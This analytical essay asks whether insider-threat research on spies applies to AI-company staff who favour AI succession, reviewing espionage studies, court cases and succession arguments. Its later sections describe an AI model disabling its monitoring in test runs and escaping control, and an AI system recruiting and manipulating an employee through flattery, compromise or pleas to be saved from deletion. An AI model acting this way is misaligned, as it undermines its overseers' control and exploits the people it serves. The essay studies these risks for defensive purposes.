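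The remaining stages should have come before her recruitment, but they came after it. Shaw and Sellers count two things as worrying behaviour: she left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis, and she alienated colleagues in her field. She did both while working for the DIA, which she joined after Cuba had recruited her. The poor official response came in 1996, more than a decade after her recruitment, when a security officer looked into a colleague's suspicion and closed the case.

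Montes did eventually have a serious crisis. In 1998 the FBI broke up the spy ring that Lucy was working on, and Montes's handlers stopped contacting her for months. She had crying spells, panic attacks and insomnia, and started taking antidepressants. The CIA's psychologists blamed the isolation, lying and fear of capture that came with spying. The critical path may help explain why nobody stopped Montes for so long, but it explains very little about why she began spying.

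### Offenders without a comparison group

Researchers built these models by studying people who had already betrayed someone. To find out what separates betrayers from everyone else, researchers would also need to study loyal colleagues with similar jobs and views.

One of the studies that Shaw and Sellers rely on found that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over any secrets. But a bad experience could be a poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel with a colleague, and most loyal employees could probably name one from the past few years. If 92% of them could, the figure would not help distinguish spies from loyal employees. The share may have risen from 78% to 92% only because more time had passed, giving more chances for something to go wrong.

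Some of the evidence might hold up if spies were compared with colleagues who never spied. In a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol, which seems far more than would be found among their colleagues. But nine of the 24 said they drank more while they were spying, so espionage may have caused some of the drinking.

After Aldrich Ames's arrest, the CIA surveyed 1,790 randomly selected employees. They said the main weaknesses that lead to espionage were emotional instability linked to ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness. But as Wilder describes it, the survey collected attitudes and opinions. If the CIA had asked the same people about their own debts, divorces and drinking, it could have compared their answers with the histories of convicted spies.

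Shaw and Sellers nevertheless write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Studying offenders alone cannot establish this. The reasoning can also become circular, because a psychologist who knows that someone was a spy may see pathology in ordinary traits. Lucy Montes remembers her sister as a distant and judgmental teenager, but many teenagers like that grow up to be reliable employees.

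Healthy, untroubled believers would test the claim, but they may be missing from the samples. Someone who drinks, quarrels and breaks rules attracts more attention than a calm person with a stable marriage and a good work record. Wilder accepts that her model describes only spies who get caught. A few known cases do look fairly untroubled from the outside. Public accounts of Ben-Ami Kadish and Hassan Abujihaad, for example, mention no grievance against their employers. They may have had private troubles that nobody recorded, but defending the models this way would make them as hard to test as Charney's theory.

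### Conviction in place of a crisis

Another reply is that believers don't need a personal crisis because they see one in the world. In Wilder's account, the crisis matters because it makes espionage look like the only way out of an unbearable situation. For Montes, a war in Nicaragua could have had the same effect as a divorce. When Nathan Laatsch offered secrets to a friendly government, he wrote about the administration's recent actions, not about money or family. On this view, an employer who looks only for debt and marital trouble will miss the people who act from conviction.

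Researchers could test the reply. If conviction can replace a personal crisis, ideological insiders should tend to start soon after a public event that outrages them, while people who spy for money should start after trouble at home. PERSEREC's published tables don't allow this comparison, but its coders recorded each person's motives, crises and starting year, so someone with access to the database could at least begin it.

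Even so, conviction can't be the whole answer. A great many Americans hated the policy towards Nicaragua as much as Montes did, and some of them must have held security clearances. But Cuban intelligence had noticed Montes and made her an offer, which most of them never received. Others who shared her opinions may have thought that spying was wrong whatever the cause, that it would achieve nothing, or that marching and voting were better ways to help. Researchers who study only spies never meet these people, so they know little about which of these reasons matters most.

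### One person among 300

As a hypothetical example of how rare betrayal can be, suppose Dana's company has 5,000 staff. Of these, 300 think AI research should belong to everyone, but only one of the 300 would steal the weights for that reason.

If the company flags everybody who holds the view, it catches the one thief and raises 299 false alarms. A flagged person is almost 17 times as likely to be the thief as an employee picked at random, but the chance is still only one in 300.

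Now add a behavioural sign, such as copying large numbers of restricted files for no obvious work reason. Suppose 2% of loyal staff do this, out of carelessness or because their work is unusual, and that the would-be thief has an 80% chance of doing it in a way the company notices:

| Whom the company flags | People flagged | False alarms | Is the thief among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the view | 300 | 299 | Yes |
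| Everyone with the sign | 101 | 100 | Yes, if the sign appears |
| People with both, if the thief shows the sign | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| People with both, if the thief does not | 6 | 6 | No |

The sign alone works better than the view alone. It produces a third as many false alarms, and it could also catch someone who wants to sell the weights for cash. Requiring both reduces the false alarms to six, which is few enough to investigate properly, but the company would then miss any thief who kept the view private.

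The last row is the dangerous outcome, and under these assumptions it happens one time in five. The company investigates six innocent people, finds nothing and may conclude that it is safe. The thief is among the 294 believers it did not investigate and still has the same access. The harm depends on what that access allows. If one person can copy the weights alone, a single undetected thief could take everything the company was trying to protect, so it also needs limits that apply to everybody, such as requiring a second person to approve large transfers.

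False alarms also do harm. Shaw and Sellers warn that aggressive investigations can make an employee more likely to act. If heavy-handed questioning turned just one of the 299 loyal believers into a thief, the search would have created as many thieves as it was meant to find.

Real betrayal is probably rarer than in this example. Wilder reports 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985 combined, two exceptional years, and 1,220,678 active top-secret clearances in 2015. Even if 20 of those clearance holders were spies, the rate would be about one in 61,000, compared with one in 5,000 at Dana's company. Undiscovered spies would raise the rate, but it would take more than 200 of them, in addition to the 20, to match the example.

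The search for Montes raised false alarms too. When DIA investigators compared some of the FBI's clues with their employee records in 2000, they got more than 100 possible matches. Scott Carmichael, the security officer who had interviewed Montes in 1996, picked her out after looking through about 20 of them. He was right, but the FBI reasonably objected that many other people fitted the same clues, and he needed nine weeks to persuade it to open a full investigation.

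### Psychological screening

Employers would prefer to identify risky people before hiring them. The Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether it should give psychological tests to most or all applicants for military, civilian and contractor jobs. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts on psychological assessment. They concluded that large-scale screening was "premature".

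Part of the reason was practical, since good assessments take time, money and trained staff. Applicants have an incentive to give false answers, and intrusive tests may put off good candidates or damage morale. The evidence was also limited. Baweja and colleagues call the link between personal predispositions and insider attacks solid, which seems too strong because they also say that studies with psychological data are rare and mostly look back at people who have already offended. The report's preface describes the critical path as a descriptive framework, not a predictive model, and Shaw and Sellers themselves say that the ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

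All nine experts wanted the department to test more people, but not everyone. They came from organisations that use or study such tests, so their support is not surprising. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the people in the highest-risk jobs, then looking more closely only at those whose results cause concern. As with combining two signs at Dana's company, each step leaves fewer innocent people to investigate. They also want tests that check for dishonest answers. Because risk changes over time, they recommend assessing people again during their careers when a colleague or supervisor reports a problem.

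Because there are so few spies to study, some researchers suggest studying more common kinds of misconduct at work. The samples would be much larger, but the results would apply to espionage only if the same traits lead to both. Someone who spies for a cause may be a model employee in every other way.

The traits in the review include narcissism, psychopathy, manipulativeness, a tendency to anger, and low sociability, none of which is a belief. A test for them might have flagged Manning, but it would probably pass a kind, steady person who thinks it would be right to take a model's weights. Asking applicants about their beliefs would not solve the problem either, even if they all told the truth. Montes said she had no thought of spying until the Cubans approached her. If that was true, a perfect interview when she joined the Justice Department would have revealed strong opinions about American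 foreign policy but no intention of betraying anyone.

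## Succession views and known insider cases at AI companies

Several well-known researchers and writers openly hold the succession view, but critics also attribute it to people who have only predicted succession. Two insider cases at AI companies that reached American courts concern trade secrets, and neither has a visible connection to this view.

### Four positions on succession

Suppose Dana tells a colleague that AI will take over from humanity. She could hold any of four positions:

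| Position | What Dana thinks | Does she hold the succession view? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI will probably become the leading form of intelligence | Not necessarily; she may dread it |
| Acceptance | That would be all right | Yes |
| Conditional welcome | It would be good if the AI were conscious, or morally better than humans | Yes, for AI that meets the condition |
| Willingness to help against others' wishes | She would help it happen even if her employer or the public objected | Usually, though she might do it for money |

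Dana can predict succession without wanting it, just as she can predict a war without wanting one. She can also want succession without being willing to help it happen against other people's wishes, for instance because she expects it to come without her. Only that willingness comes close to an ideological motive, and it becomes one only if she acts on it.

A short remark often fits several positions. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say what would happen to the humans, though Marcus's reading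 is a natural one. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported Musk's remark that a human economy would one day seem quaint, a forecast that does not show whether he favours that outcome.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same metaphor in 2017. He guessed that humans would either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it, and he called merging "probably our best-case scenario". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that he regards human extinction as the best case. That conclusion follows only if a person who has merged with a machine no longer counts as human, but Altman seems to see merging as a way for people to survive.

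"Successionist" also has narrower and broader meanings. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) uses it for people who consider AI humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that this definition leaves out people who want transformed versions of themselves, rather than a separate AI, to displace the biological species.

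Other people want AI to take charge while humans live on. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for letting AI make most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned (reliably pursuing the goals its makers intend), coherent and well tested.

### Richard Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

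1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is probably the easiest to doubt, since the most intelligent people don't usually run countries. But the gap between people and a superintelligence might be far larger than any gap between people. The argument supports only a prediction of succession, which Sutton says could turn out well or badly. He also includes succession to humans augmented with AI.

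Sutton also argues that building intelligence would be a triumph for science and the humanities, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. He considers it a major transition in the history of the universe, comparable to the appearance of stars, planets and life. Until now, he argues, intelligent beings have made more of themselves without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who did understand it could change it in new ways and much faster. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends embracing this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

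Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. He also considers the current world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that kinship is not reassuring in itself, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what kind of revolution would follow. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them not to feel entitled to control it just because humans were here first.

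He also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This principle counts against helping AI to take over against the public's will. The principle is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot freely agree to something they have no power to refuse. Perhaps he means that individuals should be free to live as they like while the wider change happens.

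Sutton does oppose some restraints on AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of an event at the University of Toronto, describes him as warning against keeping AI agents in an inferior position. But he makes that argument in public, without recommending that anyone deceive an employer.

### Worthy successors and descendants

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj. The word "worthy" means that his welcome is conditional. In *Richard Sutton* and other episodes of his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests what should come after humanity and how to define and create a worthy successor. When the writer Robert Wright (2026) interviewed him, they discussed whether it matters that an AI is sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid.

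Another guest was the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. In the subtitle of the episode, *Martin Rees*, Faggella summarises Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". On that summary, Rees would have no reason to step aside for a machine that was highly intelligent but not conscious.

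The comparison with offspring is older than either podcast. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in the title of his 1988 book about intelligent machines, *Mind Children*. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) names him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body. By this second-hand account, Moravec hoped at least partly that people would become machines, which is closer to Altman's idea of a merge than to Faggella's idea of a successor.

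The economist Robin Hanson considers AI systems literal descendants of humans. In his Overcoming Bias post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In his general version of Darwin's theory, a descendant is any later thing that inherits features from an earlier one and can pass them on. He thinks AI systems fit this definition because humans have long passed on behaviour through culture as well as DNA, and AI systems are now absorbing as much human culture as they can.

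Even if AIs are our descendants, it doesn't follow that people should indulge them. Evolution may explain why parents favour their children, but not what anyone should value. One response to the essay is that people care about particular people and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such. Hanson's own test also favours descendants who do the least harm to the other descendants, and an AI that killed everyone would do very badly on it. An AI descendant could also be a rival, since humans and AI would be alive at the same time.

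### The main objection

*Why I am not a successionist* argues against AI succession with a thought experiment about chimpanzees. Humans evolved from creatures much like chimps, so those creatures were succeeded by their own descendants. In the thought experiment, chimps instead raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The paper accepts that the llamas' world might contain more total good but still prefers a slower future in which humanity's actual descendants spread through space. It makes an exception if human extinction is almost certain anyway, because a worthy AI successor would then be better than nothing.

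A supporter of AI succession can answer that preferring humans is only favouritism towards one's own kind. If AIs really were wiser and happier than humans, it is hard to say why the universe should belong to humans. The disagreement is partly about whether only the total value matters, regardless of who has it, or whether people may reasonably give extra weight to their own descendants. Most people give extra weight to their own families and don't think it wrong.

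Another objection is practical and does not depend on that dispute. Someone may welcome a conscious and benevolent successor but be unable to tell whether a particular AI is either. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent before giving it control, and what role most people's consent would play. A believer in worthy succession who takes this objection seriously should want more testing and slower development, much as an opponent would.

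### Second-hand reports of private views

The most alarming claims about AI developers usually come from secondhand accounts of what they said. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore summarises a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". In his headline, Landymore says they secretly hope for this outcome, but in his opening he describes some of them as fairly comfortable with AI replacing or destroying humanity, which is a much weaker attitude than hoping for it.

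Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay in November 2026. She quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He was making a prediction with some resignation, so it would be unfair to count him as wanting succession. She also reports overhearing people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it, which expresses the succession view. None of these people can be identified or asked to clarify.

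Reports about famous people need similar caution. Teslo writes that Musk first became interested in AI to oppose the successionism of Larry Page, Google's co-founder. That is her description of Page's view, not his own. Fortune reported that the investor Peter Thiel struggled to answer when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. His hesitation doesn't show which of the four positions he holds, if any.

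### How common these views are

The most relevant surveys don't measure support for succession. The largest, from 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. In one version of its extinction question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

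Those figures show how likely researchers think the outcome is, not whether they want it. Someone who answered 60% may be working to prevent it, and someone who answered 1% may welcome it. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, although people who favour a handover to AI want to avoid extinction and would accept some form of disempowerment.

Results also depend heavily on who is sampled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of attendees at a Harvard event, whose median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap between the two results partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and the more than two years between them. A journalist who asks about succession at a San Francisco party faces the same selection problem with a much smaller sample.

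Two surveys covered related subjects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked more than 500 AI researchers, among other things, whether AI could ever be sentient and able to suffer. The answer is relevant to people who would welcome AI successors only if they were conscious, but a researcher can think that AI may one day suffer and still want humans to stay in charge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so they might interpret a question about succession in quite different ways.

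Personal impressions conflict on how common successionism is. Teslo says that it doesn't seem common and that most people she meets want humanity to survive, though many see a handover as one of the better outcomes. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. Both impressions could be right if they describe different groups or different versions of the view, but neither is based on a count.

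An adequate survey would include separate questions on each of the four positions and sample people with access to the most advanced models. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview about Silicon Valley's beliefs, points out that very few people can build such systems, so their personal views carry unusual weight. A survey of all AI researchers could easily miss their views.

Respondents might also hide an unpopular view. Researchers sometimes deal with this by giving half the sample a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% of people probably agree with the sensitive statement. But with 250 people in each half, chance could easily move that estimate by ten percentage points, so the method would need a very large sample to measure a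 rare view.

### Michael Druggan's dismissal from xAI

In July 2025 Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, announced that the company had dismissed him over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". TechIssuesToday reports that he associated himself with the worthy successor movement. When another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan replied "Selfish tbh" in a post that was later deleted.

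PUPUWEB's *Could AI's Wild Ethics Debate at xAI Impact Your Job Security?* quotes Druggan's argument that an AI might have 10<sup>100</sup> times the moral significance of a human, and that stopping it would then be "extremely selfish", even if it threatened his own life. The argument depends almost entirely on that number. Even if creating such an AI would kill all of the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people alive and had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the expected gain would equal the moral significance of 10<sup>88</sup> humans, vastly more than the loss. Anyone who accepts both the figure and this kind of calculation would have to favour almost any gamble on AI. But Druggan seems to have offered the figure as a supposition, and no known measurement could support it.

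By his account, he was dismissed for an opinion he stated openly, though xAI may have had other reasons. The reports contain no accusation that he took files, damaged a system or deceived his employer, so this is not a case of betrayal.

Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he had complained repeatedly and was fired shortly before he was due to present his concerns to xAI's leaders. He sued. If both men's accounts are accurate, xAI dismissed one employee who talked about AI mattering more than people and another who wanted to make AI safer, and both had argued openly.

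### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded them to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

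While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential backers it would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technical talent. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

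A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government while he was copying the files.

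On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The standard range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

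The US government later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Business ambition is the most obvious motive. Ding started copying files about a month before the date NDTV Profit gives for his talks with Rongshu, so he may have wanted something to offer before he had a particular job in mind. Attachment to China could also have played a part. The August ruling doesn't exclude this, because the judge decided only what prosecutors had proved about Ding's intentions towards the Chinese government. Accounts of the case don't mention any view of his on whether AI should replace humanity.

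### xAI's lawsuits over Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on Grok, which gave him broad access to the company's technology. xAI sued him in August 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) reports the company's allegations that Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in two stages, copied documents to a personal system on the day the last of the money became available, and resigned three days later. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI.

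xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and then signed a statement that he had returned everything. According to the company, he later admitted taking its information, both verbally and in a handwritten document. These are one side's claims, and Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

xAI brought a separate case against OpenAI, which a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed in June 2026. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything. She did not allow the company to amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Her ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it did not decide whether Li took the documents.

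If he did copy anything, his motive is uncertain. He already had the $7 million and the new job, so he didn't need to copy anything to get either. He may have wanted to do well at OpenAI, or to keep work he regarded as partly his own. The allegations don't include any wish to advance AI at humanity's expense.

### Acts for an AI's sake

An insider could act for an AI's sake by copying a model out of the company to save it from deletion, or by weakening a safety test so that the model could escape human control. Ding's conduct was not of this kind, and neither was the conduct xAI alleges against Li. But two cases are too few to show that nobody has done this.

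Court cases would also be a poor place to look for ideological sabotage. Google and xAI had valuable secrets that another business could use, which gave them a reason to sue or help prosecutors. If an employee deliberately weakened a safety test, the company would have no competitor to sue and might not want customers to hear about it. It might also mistake the sabotage for carelessness.

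## Whether the insider research applies to technologists who favour AI succession

Someone who wants AI companies to guard against employees with the succession view could argue as follows:

1. Some staff at AI companies hold the succession view.
2. Some of them have access that matters, to model weights, training or safety decisions.
3. The view can work as an ideological motive.
4. Ideological insiders are more persistent, better hidden or more damaging than other insiders.
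5. Sooner or later, such a person would have an occasion to act.
6. Employers should therefore treat the view as a security risk.

The conclusion could be wrong even if all five premises were true, because an employer may be unable to reduce a real risk by looking at people's opinions. The evidence is also much stronger for some premises than for others.

### Who holds the view and what they can reach

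The first premise, that some technologists favour AI succession, is safe to accept. Michael Druggan, who says xAI dismissed him over his posts, has publicly stated a version of this view. Nobody has counted how many others agree with him, but a few would be enough for the argument.

How many of these technologists have important access depends on the company. For its 2024 report on preventing theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and decide who may read them. The experts disagreed about how many people should have this access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

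The more people who can read the weights, the more likely it is that at least one of them favours AI succession. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 2% of staff hold this view and that opinions don't affect who has access. If ten people can read the weights, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them holds the view. With 50 people the chance is 64%, and with 500 it is close to 100%.

Know-how is harder to restrict. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and researchers' memories, and a short conversation may be enough to pass some of it on. Most researchers at an AI company therefore have access to something valuable. However, while stolen weights are ready to run, a stolen training technique is useful only to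 someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

Safety decisions may involve the fewest people. Perhaps only two or three employees run a particular test and write the summary that executives read. At a large company, someone with the succession view probably has useful access of some kind. Whether that person could do serious harm alone depends on the company's controls, which the premise doesn't cover.

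### From a view to a motive

The succession view could become a motive only if it led someone to act, and it gives unusually poor guidance on which actions would advance it. Ana Montes could be fairly sure that telling Cuba about American operations would help Cuba. Suppose Dana wants AI to succeed humanity and is thinking about publishing her company's model weights. She would risk prison without knowing whether publication would speed up AI development by letting more people work on the model or slow it down by frightening governments into restrictions.

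People who think succession is inevitable have even less reason to take risks. If AI will take over no matter what Dana does, she can keep her salary and wait. This is an extreme case of the free-rider dilemma that Burkett describes.

Two kinds of believer might not be content to wait. One thinks so much value depends on AI succession that even a tiny chance of helping it along justifies almost anything. The other cares about a particular system. If Dana is convinced that a model her company plans to delete is conscious, copying it would achieve what she wants, but she would have to do it before the deletion. This second motive is easier to imagine leading to a crime, but someone could want to save a model from deletion without favouring AI succession.

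The succession view can therefore work as an ideological motive, but probably for only a small share of the people who hold it.

### What the spy research adds

There is only limited support for the premise that ideological insiders are more dangerous than others. Modest evidence suggests that they last longer as spies. Refusing money makes them only somewhat harder to detect, and access is a better explanation than motive for the damage spies do. Burkett reports that counterintelligence officers see an ideological agent as a much greater threat than one who wants money. Their professional opinion is worth taking seriously, though famous cases such as Kim Philby's have probably influenced it.

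The best reason to expect more damage from ideological insiders is that some of them want their employer's work to end. That reason doesn't apply to Dana, who favours AI succession and wants the work to continue. She has much less reason to destroy the company's weights than a colleague who is convinced that AI will kill everyone. She would object to the safeguards, so she would have fewer targets, but weakening a safeguard could still do enormous harm.

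### Whether an occasion would arise

Spies who volunteer need someone to give their information to. According to Herbig, the most common first step for American volunteers since 1990 has been to contact a foreign embassy, but AI has no embassy to contact. Spies who are recruited need someone to approach them, as the Cubans approached Montes. If an occasion for betrayal means meeting a recipient or a recruiter, most people who favour AI succession will never have one.

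Ordinary work at an AI company provides other occasions. The company sets a date for retiring a model, a safety test gives an unclear result a week before a release, or a team asks permission to give a model more freedom on the company's network. Dana does not have to look for such decisions, because they come up with every new model. The premise is therefore plausible for harm done through her normal duties, but much weaker for theft.

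### How AI staff differ from known spies

Manuel Rocha pretended to hold the opposite of his real beliefs, but people with the succession view often state it on podcasts and social media. If Dana is open about it, her manager can take it into account when reading her reports, so the company is less likely to be surprised. But if companies start dismissing people for the view, the believers who remain will be those who keep quiet, and the companies will know less about their staff than they do now.

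Someone who acts for AI also needs no hostile state. They are less capable without a handler to teach them tradecraft, calm their nerves or supply a cover story, but investigators also lose some of their best opportunities to catch them. The FBI drew out Rocha and Kendall Myers by posing as Cuban intelligence, and it is hard to see whom an undercover officer would impersonate to draw out Dana. She would also send no letters to an embassy and make no trips to meet a handler, so the company would have to notice her by itself.

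An AI company's aims may overlap with the believer's, since both want more capable AI, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency did not share Montes's aims. For most of her career, Dana can serve her cause by doing her job well, and this probably reduces the risk more than any other difference does. Her belief and her duty conflict only when the company holds back, for instance by delaying a release or restricting what a model may do. The overlap also makes warning signs harder to recognise, because impatience with safety checks can look like enthusiasm for the product.

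The comparison with spies is weaker if the company's leaders also favour AI succession. A chief executive who weakens a safety test is not disobeying anyone at the company, and the people at risk are the public. This still counts as an insider threat, because the definition covers harm to those an organisation protects, but security staff who report to the executive are poorly placed to stop it.

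The last difference is that harm could come from a lenient judgement or from doing nothing. Suppose a new model tries to switch off its monitoring in three of 200 test runs, and Dana has to decide whether this is a fault in the test or a reason to delay the release. She would not much mind if AI escaped human control, so she calls it a fault and doesn't ask for more runs. She hasn't copied anything, and she may not have lied. Someone who would never steal might do this without feeling that they had done wrong, and they wouldn't need a personal crisis or anyone to pass information to. This difference increases the risk, and the espionage databases cannot measure it because they record people who collected or passed information.

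Lenient judgements are also common among people who don't want AI to take over. A reviewer may be tired, optimistic about the model or afraid of annoying a manager who has promised a release date. The succession view could add little harm compared with ordinary commercial pressure, and a company that looked only for people who hold that view would miss most of the lenient judgements.

### An AI system as recruiter

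An AI system could benefit from a betrayal without asking for it. If Dana copied a model to save it from deletion, she would be most like a volunteer, and the model would take no active part.

A system that sought Dana's help would be more like a recruiter. Burkett describes recruitment as a cycle of six stages: spotting a candidate, assessing them, developing the relationship, recruiting them, handling and training them, and either passing them to another officer or ending contact. An assistant that Dana uses all day would have an advantage in the first two stages, because she might mention her debts or her manager while asking it for help. To use this information, the system would need an aim of its own, a way to hide that aim from the company, and some memory of earlier conversations. The four MICE motives give a rough idea of what a system with all three could offer her.

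Money is probably the weakest inducement an AI system could offer. The system has no salary, so it would have to obtain funds and move them to Dana, which could leave records at both ends of the transfer. It could offer her something else of value, such as help with a business, but she can already get much of that through normal use. Payment is not essential, though. Of the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying in 1990 or later, 68% received no payment, although not all of them by choice.

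Ideology is a more natural appeal, because the system would be asking on behalf of the cause itself. A Cuban officer could only describe the revolution to Montes, but an AI could tell Dana that it was conscious and that her company was about to destroy it. This might move someone who pities the system and has never heard of the succession view. A believer who would welcome only a conscious or benevolent successor has good reason to want more evidence than the system's word, because a system trained on human writing can produce a convincing plea whether or not it feels anything.

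The system could coerce Dana if it had seen something embarrassing in Dana's messages. But Dana could report it to colleagues who are able to turn it off, whereas a foreign intelligence officer is backed by a government. Compromise seems more likely than an outright threat. An employee who has broken a rule might ask an assistant to help cover it up, and then only the two of them would know about it.

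Ego may be the easiest of the four motives to exploit. Burkett thinks the excitement of spying soon fades, but says that building an agent's confidence can do a lot to keep them productive. An AI system can offer encouragement at any hour. Praise means less when every user gets it, but a believer might value it more than most people would. If Dana expects AI to become the leading form of intelligence, she may care more about its good opinion than about her manager's.

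MICE omits affection as a motive, but people can become attached to a conversational system and may then want to please it, even if they have no theory about the future of intelligence.

### Evidence on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts persuaded ordinary participants recruited online. The study does not show that AI can change the minds of experts, because they served only as persuaders.

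In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and were paid to research them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

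In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading them to betray their employer. Each participant risked at most £1 for a cause that most people already approve of, and nobody had to deceive a friend or fear arrest. The participants also talked to a stranger without knowing whether the stranger was a person or a machine. The threefold difference in donations does not indicate how many more people an AI could recruit as spies than a human officer could.

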